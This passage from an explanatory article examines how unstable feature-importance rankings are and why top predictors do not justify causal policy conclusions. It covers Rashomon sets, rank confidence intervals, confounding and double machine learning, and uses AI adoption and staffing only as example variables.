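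The two ranges do not overlap, so AI use ranks first in every linear model within the tolerance. But if the tolerance is 0.06, the set includes 0.47·X1 + 0.53·X2, which gives AI staff 0.51 and AI use 0.49. Which feature ranks first therefore depends on a 0.01 difference in tolerance, which is far too small to measure reliably with 100 test sectors.

Researchers can also use the method to study a model they cannot inspect, such as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to judge the risk of reoffending. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici trained a broad class of models to predict COMPAS scores from public records in Broward County, Florida, and computed how much any accurate model in the class could rely on race, sex and unmeasured proxies for them. They concluded that these were probably not the dominant factors in the score. To reach this conclusion, they had to assume that at least one accurate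 model in the class relies on those features as much as COMPAS does.

Computing a range is still an open problem for complicated model classes such as neural networks. A range also doesn't show which of its values are typical, and its upper limit can be a score that only one odd formula produces. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) raises this second objection and instead estimates a distribution of importance over the near-equal models. It also checks whether that distribution remains stable when the data change slightly.

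### Faithful, stable and complete

*The Attribution Impossibility* turns this disagreement between models into a theorem about rankings. It defines three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher score in that model.
- It is stable if it stays the same whichever model the training happens to produce.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair.

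The theorem assumes that for some pair of features there are two models, f and f′, that score the pair in opposite orders. The paper calls this the Rashomon property. Under this assumption, no ranking can have all three properties.

To prove this, suppose that AI use scores higher under f and AI staff scores higher under f′. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say AI use above AI staff. If the ranking is stable, it keeps that order when training produces f′. But a ranking that is faithful to f′ must put AI staff above AI use, which is a contradiction. If the ranking had put AI staff first, the same argument would apply to f.

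The team verified the theorem in the proof checker Lean, so the logic is not in doubt. The theorem's relevance in practice depends on whether and how often its assumption holds. The paper shows that the assumption must hold for interchangeable features, which are features whose columns can be swapped without changing the distribution of the data. If the algorithm also treats all columns alike and its training is random, a single model is equally likely to rank the pair in either order.

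To find out how common instability is, the researchers surveyed 77 public data sets. In each one they looked for pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 in either direction, trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds, and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value on a fixed set of up to 500 cases. They called a data set unstable if, for at least one correlated pair, more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20) disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. By this definition, 52 of the 77 data sets (68%) were unstable.

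The paper's introduction describes this as the "most important feature" changing in 68% of data sets, but the survey did not measure that. The unstable pair could be anywhere in the ranking, including near the bottom, where it would matter little. The definition also makes instability more likely in data sets with many features, since they have more pairs and a single unstable pair is enough to count. The rate was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

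The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound because a test with 20 models will often miss a pair that is just over the threshold. But this leaves out pairs below the threshold that are wrongly counted as unstable. By the paper's calculation, a pair whose order flips only 5% of the time has a 7.5% chance of being counted as unstable. If a data set had ten such pairs and they behaved independently, the chance of at least one being wrongly counted would be 54%. The survey still shows that most of these data sets contain some correlated pair whose order depends on the seed.

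### Correlated but not interchangeable

Features in policy data are rarely interchangeable. AI use and AI staff have a correlation of 0.9, but only AI use appears in the rule for incidents. The theorem still applies if even one model ranks AI staff first, so the useful question is how often models do so.

For ordinary linear regression, the uncertainty in a ranking can be calculated. If an analyst fits a regression to a sample of sectors and computes permutation importance with unlimited test data, AI staff rank first about one time in ten with 30 training sectors and about one time in a hundred with 100. More data settles the order here, but if two features were interchangeable, each would still rank first half the time, however many sectors there were.

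*The Attribution Impossibility* tests this with simulations in which two correlated features have different effects. When the correlation is 0.5 and the effects are 1.1 and 0.9, the order never flips. At a correlation of 0.9, two of the paper's tables conflict. One shows the order flipping 48% of the time for effects of 1.1 and 0.9, and 19% of the time for effects of 1.35 and 0.65. The other, a finer table, shows no flips in either case. Both tables show that the order is random for equal effects and stable for effects of 1.5 and 0.5, but finding where in between it becomes reliable would take a new simulation.

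The real data sets also show that correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. In the breast cancer data, the worst perimeter and worst area of a patient's cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and almost the same importance, and their order flips in 48% of comparisons. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but different importance, and their order flips in 2%. In a set of 32,581 consumer loans, three pairs of features were correlated, one of them at 0.86, and none was unstable. So an analyst who finds two correlated features should retrain the model and count the flips before concluding that their order is meaningless.

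### Averaging the scores

Since no ranking can have all three properties, the paper gives up completeness. Its method, DASH, works as follows:

1. Train about 25 models with different seeds.
2. Compute each feature's mean absolute SHAP value in each model.
3. Average these values across the models.
4. For each pair, divide the average difference between the two scores by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the difference across models divided by √25.
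5. If the result is below 1.96, report the two features as tied.

In one simulation with correlated features, the order of a pair of features flipped 16% to 19% of the time with a single model and 3% to 4% of the time with an average of 25 models.

Step 5 is essential because averaging can only settle the order of features that really differ. If two features are interchangeable, averaging shrinks the difference between their scores but leaves its sign random, so a ranking of the averages would flip as often as before.

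How many models that takes depends on the size of the difference. For an error rate of 5%, the paper's formula is

M = 2.71 · σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the true difference between the average scores and σ is the standard deviation of the difference from one model to the next. For worst perimeter and worst area, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so M is about 120. With 25 models the order of that pair still flipped 30% of the time. The paper reports no flips with 50, but the experiment only had 50 models, so every average of 50 was presumably the same average.

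The 25 models also have to differ. Unless the analyst sets XGBoost to sample rows or columns, it uses all of them, and changing the seed, as the paper's code example does, produces 25 copies of one model. Even if the models differ, they all learn from the same cases, so their average doesn't show what would have happened with another sample of sectors. The regression example above has no seed, and averaging 25 regressions on the same 30 sectors would not change the one-in-ten chance of a wrong order.

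### Averaging the models instead

In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) argue instead for averaging the models' predictions to form one combined model, then computing that model's importance scores.

The two procedures can give quite different results. Suppose training produces the half-and-half model and 1.5·X1 − 0.5·X2 equally often. The average of their predictions is exactly X1, the best possible model. The mean absolute SHAP values are:

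| | AI use | AI staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.5·X1 − 0.5·X2 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Average of the two scores | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Score of the averaged model | 0.80 | 0 |

The models make opposite mistakes about staff numbers. These mistakes cancel when the analyst averages the predictions, but not when the analyst averages the scores, because the absolute value has already removed the minus sign. With permutation importance, AI staff would similarly score 0.45 if the analyst averaged the models' scores and 0 if the analyst scored the averaged predictions.

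Paillard and colleagues prove a general version of this for scores based on prediction error, such as drop-and-refit importance. They want to estimate a feature's importance for the best possible model. One part of the error in that estimate comes from the finite test set and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Another part comes from the trained model being worse than the best one. For flexible models such as neural networks, this second part usually shrinks more slowly and so dominates. Averaging scores reduces the noise but does not improve the average model. An averaged prediction is at least as accurate as its members are on average, for squared error and other convex losses, and strictly more accurate for squared error if the members differ. The researchers found the same advantage for averaging predictions in benchmark data and in a large study of blood proteins from the UK Biobank, particularly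 for flexible models.

Averaging predictions removes only the mistakes that differ between models. If every model relies too heavily on staff numbers, because AI use is missing from the data or the sample happens to overstate their importance, the combined model will too.

Which procedure to use depends on what the ranking is meant to describe. To estimate which features predict incidents in general, it makes sense to combine the models first, since the errors of individual models don't matter for that purpose. To find out how much the explanation would change if a ministry retrained its model every year, the analyst needs the separate scores and their spread, which the combined model doesn't show. An auditor asking why a particular deployed model flagged a sector needs that model's own scores rather than either average. The tie rule in DASH is still useful with combined models, because an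 analyst can train several of them and check whether they agree on the order.

### Confidence intervals for scores

A confidence interval has to be for a specific quantity, and *xplainfi* distinguishes three. The first is the importance of a feature to a particular trained model. The second is its importance to a learning algorithm, averaged over the models the algorithm would produce from different samples of the same size. The third is its importance to the best possible predictor.

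For a particular model, the analyst can compute how much the error on each test case rises when a feature is shuffled, then treat the cases as a sample to get an interval for the feature's importance. This takes little computation, and most software could offer it. The interval covers only the first two sources of uncertainty in this section's table, which are the test cases and, with enough repeats of the shuffle, the approximation.

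For a learning algorithm, the analyst has to retrain on many random splits of the data. The resulting scores look more consistent than they should, because the training sets overlap. The R package includes a correction by Nadeau and Bengio, which replaces the usual variance of the average, s²/m, with

(1/m + n_test/n_train) · s²

where m is the number of splits and s² is the variance of the scores across them. With 25 splits and 90% of the cases used for training, the settings that the package's documentation cites for this test, the corrected interval is 1.9 times as wide as the naive one. Retraining more often does not shrink it to nothing, since the second term stays.

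Mean absolute SHAP values need more care. The overfitted model from the discussion of SHAP was X1 + 0.5·R, where R is random numbers. On 100 sectors, the naive 95% interval for R's score is roughly 0.34 to 0.46. The interval fairly describes how much this model uses R, but R's importance to the best predictor is zero. Testing the same model on more sectors would only narrow the interval around the wrong number, because absolute values cannot cancel out and the model's errors therefore push the score in one direction.

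*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, by Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, gives the first confidence intervals on this scale for a feature's importance to the best predictor. They show that the naive average is reliable only if the model's error shrinks faster than 1/√n, which is not achievable in practice. Their estimator adds correction terms that cancel the main effect of the model's errors. The absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, which breaks the usual theory, so they replace it with a smooth curve that approaches the absolute value as the sample grows. The mean squared SHAP value is easier to handle because it has no such corner.

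### Why intervals for scores are not intervals for ranks

A feature's rank depends on the other features' scores as well as its own. Comparing two features directly is better than checking whether their intervals overlap. Scores computed on the same cases tend to rise and fall together, so the difference between them can be clear even when their intervals overlap. But a ranking of 20 features involves 190 pairwise comparisons, and some will look significant by chance.

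Resampling the cases and recording how often each feature gets each rank is not a reliable way to measure a ranking's uncertainty. Neuhof and Benjamini found that intervals built this way often fail to contain the true ranks. Noise makes the observed scores more spread out than the true ones, and resampling starts from the observed scores, so nearly tied features look better separated than they are.

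Their method builds on *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018), which ranked Dutch hospitals. It tests every pair of features in both directions, using the differences between their scores on each case, and adjusts the p-values so that the chance of even one wrong conclusion is at most 5%. With rank 1 as the top, each of p features then gets the interval

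from 1 + (number of features significantly above it) to p − (number significantly below it)

All the intervals contain the true ranks at once with a probability of at least 95%.

Here is an invented example with four features, scored for one model on 100 sectors.

| Feature | Score | 95% interval for the score | Interval for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use | 0.60 | 0.44 to 0.76 | 1 to 2 |
| AI staff | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 | 1 to 3 |
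| Revenue | 0.42 | 0.28 to 0.56 | 2 to 3 |
| Average firm age | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.16 | 4 |

The score intervals of the top three features all overlap. Suppose the difference between AI use and revenue, 0.18, has a standard error of 0.06 because the two scores move together. The difference is then 3.0 standard errors, with a one-sided p-value of 0.002. AI use and AI staff differ by 0.10 with a standard error of 0.05, or 2.0 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.024. AI staff and revenue differ by 0.08 with a standard error of 0.06, which gives a p-value of 0.09. Firm age is more than 4 standard errors below each of the others.

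Holm's procedure is one of the two adjustments that Neuhof and Benjamini use. Six pairs and two directions give 12 tests, so the procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on until one fails. The three comparisons with firm age pass. AI use against revenue also passes, because its p-value of 0.002 is below 0.05/9 = 0.0056. AI use against AI staff fails, because its p-value of 0.024 is above 0.05/8 = 0.0063, although it would have counted as significant if tested alone.

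The remaining ranking is a partial order. AI use ranks above revenue, and AI use, revenue and AI staff all rank above firm age. AI staff could rank above AI use, between AI use and revenue, or below revenue. The top feature could therefore be AI use or AI staff, and AI use, AI staff and revenue are all candidates for the top two.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, avoid adjusting for every pair by testing only the top of the list, which is what readers usually care about. Their test accounts for the leading feature being there partly by luck. It starts with the winner, works down the ranking and stops at the first place it cannot confirm. If the scores in the example are independent, as the method assumes, the p-value for AI use being first is 0.38, so the test confirms no places. A variant that ignores the order within the top group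 does confirm that AI use, AI staff and revenue are the top three.

They also offer algorithms that keep sampling feature combinations for SHAP until the top features are settled. This guards against noise in the approximation, but the next model the analyst trains could have a different top three.

Economists face the same problem when they rank places. Mogstad and colleagues (2023) developed confidence sets for ranks and applied them to rankings of neighbourhoods by social mobility and of countries by school achievement. The R package *csranks* (2024) computes such sets. These include a set that contains all the true top τ items with a chosen probability and usually has more than τ members. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) adapts the approach to counts, such as the number of survey respondents who support each political party.

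All the rank intervals in the example describe one trained model. To include uncertainty from the training data, Neuhof and Benjamini repeat the analysis with retrained models in place of test cases, so that each model supplies one set of scores. They trained each random forest on 3,000 cases resampled from criminal records, and the order was still uncertain after 10 forests. Their test assumes that the sets of scores are independent, which is only roughly true when the training samples overlap. The Nadeau and Bengio correction handles this problem for scores, and without a similar correction the rank intervals will be too narrow.

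## The argument from top predictor to policy lever

Suppose an analyst has data on many sectors but no column for AI use. The analyst chooses a suitable score, retrains the model many times and tests which ranks the data can settle, and the number of AI staff still comes first. A minister who responds with a hiring freeze is relying on an argument that usually goes unwritten:

1. The importance score describes the model correctly.
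2. The model describes the data well.
3. The association between the feature and the outcome reflects a causal effect of the feature.
4. A policy can move the feature, and the effect is large for what it costs.
5. The relationship survives the policy.

Conclusion: the government should act on the top feature.

The analyst can check the premises about the score and the model with the data at hand, and both hold here. Marginal SHAP correctly shows that the model depends on staff numbers. The model's error on new sectors is 1.19, against 2.00 for predicting the average, so it has learned a real pattern. The other premises are about the effects of intervening, and the data set contains no interventions.

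### Two causal stories behind the same data

The analyst now has the column for AI use again, and an unlimited number of sectors. The equations below describe two of the causal stories that could explain the correlation between AI use and AI staff. In both, incidents equal AI use (X1) plus noise, and e is a random term with variance 0.19 that is unrelated to everything else.

- Use first: sectors adopt AI and then hire people to run it, so X2 = 0.9·X1 + e.
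- Hiring first: sectors hire AI staff, who then find places to use AI, so X1 = 0.9·X2 + e.

| | Use first | Hiring first |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of AI use and of AI staff | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Correlation between them | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Slope of incidents on staff alone | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Slope of incidents on staff, holding AI use fixed | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of a policy that adds one standard deviation of staff | 0 | 0.9 |

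If all the variables are normally distributed, their averages, variances and correlations determine the whole distribution, so the two stories produce identical data. Every importance score is a calculation on the data, or on a model trained on the data, so it comes out the same under both. Only the effect of the policy differs. (When the variables are not normal, some algorithms can work out the direction, but only by assuming a particular form for the equations.)

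A more powerful model would not help. *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?* discusses the idea that causal inference is a kind of prediction, of what the outcome would be under a supposition that may be false. It also asks why researchers shouldn't apply machine learning to public health data without causal rules. With the staffing data, a better model would learn the same distribution more exactly, but that distribution is compatible with both explanations.

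Controlling for AI use is not enough either. It gives a slope of 0 for staff, which is correct if AI use comes before hiring but wrong if hiring comes first.

### When adjusting helps and when it harms

In *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem*, D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett (2023) built four data sets to teach this point. Each has 100 cases, an exposure X, an outcome Y and a third variable Z. In all four, the slope of Y on X is 1 and the correlation between X and Z is 0.7, and you can't tell from the scatter plots which data set is which.

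| Role of Z | Slope ignoring Z | Slope adjusting for Z | True effect of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder: Z causes X and Y | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Mediator: X causes Z, which causes Y | 1 | 0.00 | 1 (none of it bypasses Z) |
| Collider: X and Y both cause Z | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| M-bias: Z shares one hidden cause with X and another with Y | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

(The 0.55 is partly due to chance, since the equations for the collider imply 0.41 with unlimited data.) Adjusting for Z corrects the estimate if Z is a confounder and biases it if Z is a collider. If Z is a mediator, adjusting biases an estimate of the whole effect, but not an estimate of only the part that bypasses Z.

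Cancer treatment is an example of confounding. Targeted drugs often improve survival, but *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) points out that doctors are more likely to prescribe them to patients with advanced disease. A survival model that doesn't include tumour stage could therefore rank the drug among the top predictors of death. If a health ministry restricted the drug on that evidence, fewer patients would get a treatment that works.

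The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) illustrates mediation with admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In one plausible causal graph, an applicant's gender influences their choice of department, which influences their chance of admission. A model that uses both variables would assign a high importance score to department and a low one to gender. The low score is useful to a university that wants to know whether its departments treat men and women alike. But if the policy question is why fewer women get in, the score hides whatever steers women towards the departments that reject most applicants.

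The same textbook illustrates colliders with hospital patients. Suppose two unrelated diseases each affect 10% of the population, and a hospital admits everyone who has either disease and nobody else. Only 10% of patients with disease A also have disease B, but every patient without A has B, because they would not otherwise be in the hospital. In a model trained on the hospital's records, the absence of A would be an excellent predictor of B, and a ministry could wrongly conclude that curing A causes B.

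The data in this example include only people who were admitted, which amounts to adjusting for admission even though nobody chose to. Entry criteria often have the same effect in studies. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (2025) gives the example of restricting a study to mothers without diabetes, which can link a treatment to an outcome through hidden causes that both relate to diabetes. The paper also cites simulations in which this kind of M-bias was seldom serious unless the dependencies were strong. In the teaching data set, too, it takes a very strong hidden cause to move the estimate from 1 to 0.88.

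In reverse causation, the outcome affects the feature. If inspectors visit firms that have had accidents, the number of inspections will predict accidents very well, and a government that wanted fewer accidents might cut inspections. *Everything Is Prediction* calls this the classic pathology of reading causes into a predictive model, because including such a feature improves accuracy but ruins the causal interpretation. High accuracy on new cases therefore doesn't show that the causal interpretation is right.

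Knowing when each variable was measured helps with some of these problems. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues made a second version of their data in which every variable has an earlier and a later measurement. Adjusting only for values of Z from before the exposure gave the right answer for the confounder, the mediator and the collider, but not for M-bias. Dates help less with the inspections. Last year's inspections came before this year's accidents, but they may have been a response to accidents the year before at the same badly run firms.

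### The subscriber simulation

The simulation by Dillon and colleagues combines several of these structures. SHAP ranked discounts, advertising spend and reported bugs highest. Of the three, only discounts affected renewal, and that effect had the wrong sign in the model.

SHAP did get one feature right, the health of the customer's regional economy. Its plotted values closely followed the true positive effect. The simulation draws the economy at random for each customer, much as in a randomized experiment, so it is unrelated to the other features and to the two hidden variables, the customer's need for the product and the bugs encountered.

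An analyst can check whether a feature is related to the other columns in a dataset, but not whether it is related to anything nobody measured. Discounts and reported bugs looked fairly independent of the other columns, but both depended on the customer's need, which was not in the data.

Mediation can lower a feature's importance score, as it did for the number of sales calls. In the simulation's formula, each call adds 0.005 to a customer's renewal score directly, 0.015 through the extra interaction it creates, and about 0.018 by increasing the customer's need for the product. Because the model also had a column for interactions, much of the effect was attributed to that column, and sales calls looked less effective than they were. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, its SHAP values agreed better with the true effect.

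They conclude that an analyst who is unsure whether to control for a feature should usually do so, because wrongly controlling for a feature tends to hide or split real effects, while wrongly leaving out a confounder tends to produce false effects. This is reasonable advice for features that precede the one of interest, but bad advice for colliders, because controlling for a collider can also produce a false effect, as in the hospital example.

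### Moving the feature

The economy also shows why a correct causal effect is not enough. A software company can't improve the regional economy to keep its subscribers.

Even for features that a government can change, importance scores are the wrong measure because they depend on how much each feature varies in the data. Suppose incidents per sector equal A + 3·B, where A and B are independent, normally distributed causes with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. The mean absolute SHAP values are 0.80 for A and 0.48 for B, so A ranks first. If the same budget would reduce either cause by 0.1, spending it on A prevents 0.1 incidents per sector, while spending it on B prevents 0.3.

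In the extreme case, the feature doesn't vary at all. If the law already requires every sector to report incidents to a regulator, the column for this duty is constant and every method gives it a score of zero, even though repealing the law could have a large effect.

The argument's conclusion also depends on a comparison, because acting on the top feature makes sense only if it does more for its cost than acting on the fifth-ranked feature or on something not in the data. Economists compare policies by measures such as the marginal value of public funds, which is the benefit to the people affected per dollar of net cost to the government. A ranking of predictors includes neither the benefit nor the cost.

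"Moving the feature" may also not describe a single policy. The number of AI staff can fall through a hiring freeze, redundancies, outsourcing or a change in job titles, and each would probably affect incidents differently. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán, who argues that policymakers cannot translate an effect into an intervention that nobody has defined. The paper favours a more pluralistic view, on which researchers may also study causes that humans cannot manipulate. That is a fair point about science, but a policy recommendation always concerns something that humans are supposed to do, so it must meet Hernán's demand for a defined intervention.

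### After the policy

A predictive model's forecasts depend on people continuing to behave as they did in its training data. *From algorithms to action* explains that in medicine, a model trained on past records estimates a patient's chance of an outcome if doctors keep making the same treatment decisions. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show what happens once doctors use it to make different ones.

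Suppose the hiring-first story is true, and the government limits how many AI staff each sector may employ. Sectors that still want AI buy it from outside suppliers. Staff numbers fall but AI use doesn't, so the policy fails even though the premise about causation was true. The effect of 0.9 was correct under the old rules but no longer applies.

A model can also stay accurate after its use has done harm. Suppose doctors withhold a demanding treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome. Some would have benefited from it, and they now do badly, as predicted. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that this can happen. The proof covers a deliberately simple setting, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But it does mean a ministry can't rely on continued accuracy as evidence that a prediction-based policy is working.

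### Decisions that need only a prediction

One defence of prediction in policy is that many decisions can be made without knowing whether the outcome's predictors cause it. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two people worried about rain. One faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance, which is worth doing only if dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella, and only needs to know how likely rain is.

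They write the payoff as π(X₀, Y), where X₀ is the decision and Y is the outcome, such as rain. The value of changing the decision slightly is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct value of the decision. It depends on Y, since an umbrella is worth more in heavy rain, so estimating it requires predicting Y. The term ∂Y/∂X₀ is the effect of the decision on the outcome, which is zero for an umbrella. Estimating this effect requires causal inference.

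Their real example is hip and knee replacement for older Americans in the Medicare insurance programme. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. They trained a model on 65,395 patients, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, to predict death between 1 and 12 months after surgery, and tested it on 32,695 others. In that period 4.2% of patients died, but among the riskiest 1% the figure was 43.5% according to the paper's table, or 56% according to its text. In a simulation, replacing the riskiest 10% of patients with eligible patients at lower risk would have avoided 10,512 futile operations and redirected $158 million a year.

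Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, estimate that predictions could help judges decide whom to release before trial in a way that reduces both crime and the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, calculate the marginal value of public funds for algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. They find that it was infinite in every case, meaning the benefits came at no net cost to the government. They recommend more research and careful evaluation before anyone scales the algorithms up.

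None of this justifies the hiring freeze, which is a rain dance because its purpose is to change the number of incidents. An umbrella would be a response team that the government stations in the sectors with the most predicted incidents, to limit the damage when they happen. Staff numbers are good enough for choosing those sectors under either causal explanation.

The defence also supports using predictions, not rankings of features. The Medicare decision uses each patient's predicted risk, regardless of which of the 3,305 variables scored highest. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that methods tuned to predict the outcome do not give very useful guarantees about the coefficients. Their paper therefore gives an analyst no reason to show a minister a chart of "top drivers".

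Umbrella decisions also need some causal knowledge, namely that umbrellas keep people dry. The Medicare study assumes that surgery helps patients who live long enough, and it would go wrong if the riskiest patients were also in the most pain. The researchers checked this and found that physiotherapy, joint injections and doctor visits for joint pain did not vary significantly with predicted risk.

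Deciding whom to help often requires estimating how much the help would change each person's outcome, as well as predicting who would do badly without it. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, studied reminders to New York college students to renew their financial aid applications. In a 2017 randomised experiment with 25,167 students, the reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline by 6.4 percentage points, from 37%. If the college could remind only half of the students, using a predictive model to pick those least likely to apply without a reminder would have achieved less than a third of the full gain, while picking half at random would achieve about half of it.

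The reminders worked best on students who were already fairly likely to apply. Targeting students by estimated effect, using a causal forest trained on the experiment, achieved about 68% of the gain. The best method achieved about 75%. It combined an ordinary prediction of who would apply anyway with a simple formula in which reminders have the largest effect on students with a middling chance of applying. Prediction was very useful in this case, once the experiment had shown how to use it.

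Others have found the same gap between risk and response. According to the American Marketing Association (2019), Eva Ascarza's study of customer retention argues that companies should target the customers who respond to an offer rather than those most likely to leave. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) used a Kenyan cash transfer programme to compare giving money to the poorest with giving it to those it would help most. Targeting on deprivation alone was attractive only if the planner had an extreme preference for redistribution. A government may have that preference, but it would then be choosing the poorest on grounds of fairness rather than effectiveness.

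Critics of prediction can also go too far. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object to an article claiming that non-causal prediction models in psychiatry may be futile or even harmful. They reply that such models aim to estimate a patient's risk, and can do this well even if their features aren't causes. They are right, and this is also a reason not to read the features as causes.

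### Rankings as a source of hypotheses

A more modest defence is that a ranking only suggests what to investigate, and that somebody will test the suggestions before acting. In the subscriber simulation, a company that ran one experiment for each of the top three features would have learned that two do nothing and that the third, discounts, helps slightly. That is better than acting on the ranking untested, but the company would have paid for three experiments without learning the value of sales calls.

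Athey and colleagues ranked features under far better conditions, since their forest estimated causal effects from an experiment. Age, grades and course credits ranked as the most important features for how strongly students responded to reminders. Athey and colleagues note that this measure gives neither the direction nor the size of any difference. Like impurity importance, it can also understate the importance of features with only a few possible values. They therefore looked separately at the yes-or-no features and found that students who had dropped out by the time of the reminders responded much less than enrolled students. Splitting students by enrolment alone separated strong from weak responders as well as the forest's estimates did.

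Dismissing a variable because it ranks low is the larger problem. If hiring comes first causally in the staffing example, it can still rank low, and someone who investigates only the top-ranked variables will never test the hiring freeze that works. A ranking can add candidates to the experts' list, but a low rank is not a good reason to remove one.

Dillon and colleagues suggest that the scores are better suited to finding possible confounders. They group features by how much information about the outcome they share. Advertising spend overlapped most with monthly usage and time since the last upgrade, the two variables that confound it. The analyst still has to decide whether an overlapping feature is a confounder or a consequence.

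### Evidence for a causal effect

Experiments are the most direct way to tell the two staffing stories apart. Suppose a government takes 200 sectors, picks 100 at random and pays them to hire one standard deviation more AI staff. Incidents have a variance of 2, so the difference between the two groups has a standard error of √(2/100 + 2/100) = 0.2. An effect of 0.9 would be clearly distinguishable from zero. Without random assignment, even data on an unlimited number of sectors couldn't settle the question. An experiment also tests the policy itself, including some of the ways people adapt to it, though a trial in a few sectors may not show what happens when every sector adapts at once.

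Governments often can't assign a policy at random, but sometimes they can exploit partial randomness. They can randomise encouragement, such as an offer of a hiring subsidy, and use it as an instrument. They can also compare trends in places that adopt a policy at different times (difference-in-differences), or compare cases just above and just below an eligibility cutoff (regression discontinuity).

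Without any of these, the analyst has to adjust for confounders, which requires a causal graph. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues advise drawing the graph with subject experts before calculating anything, then adjusting only for variables that block the non-causal routes between the feature and the outcome. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) gives the two conditions this adjustment needs. Unconfoundedness means that, among cases with the same values of the adjustment variables, the treatment is as good as random. Overlap means that treated and untreated cases both exist at every combination of those values.

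### Double machine learning

If there are many confounders and their effects follow no simple formula, the analyst can use machine learning for the adjustment. The standard method comes from *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016). A common version assumes that

Y = θ·D + g(C) + noise

where D is the feature of interest, C stands for the confounders, g is an unknown function and θ is the effect to estimate. The steps are:

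1. Use the causal graph to choose C. It must not contain consequences of D.
2. Split the cases at random into several groups, or folds.
3. For each fold, train two models on the other folds, one that predicts D from C and one that predicts Y from C.
4. In the fold that was left out, subtract both predictions from the actual values. The remainders are the parts of D and Y that the confounders do not explain.
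5. Pool the folds and regress the remainders of Y on the remainders of D. The slope is the estimate of θ, and it comes with an ordinary confidence interval.

The name refers to the two models. An analyst could use just one, subtracting the estimated g(C) from Y and regressing the result on D, but then every error in that model carries into the estimate. In the use-first story, staff numbers have no effect and AI use is the confounder. Machine-learning models usually shrink their coefficients to avoid overfitting. If the shrinkage is 10%, the one-model estimate is 0.09 and the two-model estimate is 0.045. If it is 1%, they are 0.009 and 0.0005. Cutting the shrinkage tenfold therefore cuts the one-model error tenfold and the two-model error almost a hundredfold, because the errors of the two models multiply.

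Splitting the data deals with a different problem. A model that has fitted the noise in its training cases leaves distorted remainders for those cases. Ahrens and colleagues simulated an instrumental-variable problem in which the true effect was zero. Boosted trees without sample splitting gave an average estimate of 0.37, and none of the confidence intervals contained zero. With splitting, the average was −0.02 and 96% of the intervals contained zero.

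In the subscriber simulation, double machine learning correctly found no evidence that advertising spend affects renewal (p = 0.85). But it wrongly estimated that discounts have a large negative effect, because the data did not include the customer's need for the product and adjusting for the other variables could not make up for that.

In the staffing data, the method estimates that staff numbers have no effect after adjusting for AI use, whichever story is true. If hiring comes first, AI use is a consequence of hiring, so adjusting for it breaks the rule in step 1, and the method can't detect this. The method correctly estimates the effect of AI use as 1 when it adjusts for staff numbers. But with 100 sectors, the standard error is 0.23, compared with 0.10 if the two features were uncorrelated, because staff numbers explain most of the variation in AI use.

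A sobering test comes from advertising. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) took 663 randomised experiments on Facebook and tried to reproduce their results by comparing users who saw an ad with users who didn't. They had more than 5,000 features for each user and used deep learning for the two models. "Lift" is the percentage by which an ad increases an outcome.

| Type of outcome | Median lift, experiments | Median lift, double machine learning |
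|---|---|---|
| Early, such as page views | 29% | 83% |
| Middle, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% |
| Late, such as purchases | 5% | 24% |

Facebook shows ads to people it expects to respond, using auctions whose details it mostly doesn't store. Gordon and colleagues therefore see this as more a data problem than a model problem. Few policy data sets have 5,000 features per case, and hardly any come with hundreds of experiments to check against.

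Even when the data include all the confounders, the choice of model matters. Ahrens and colleagues re-estimated how the pay offered for small online jobs affects how quickly someone takes them, adjusting for the text of the job description. Different reasonable machine-learning methods led to substantively different conclusions.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

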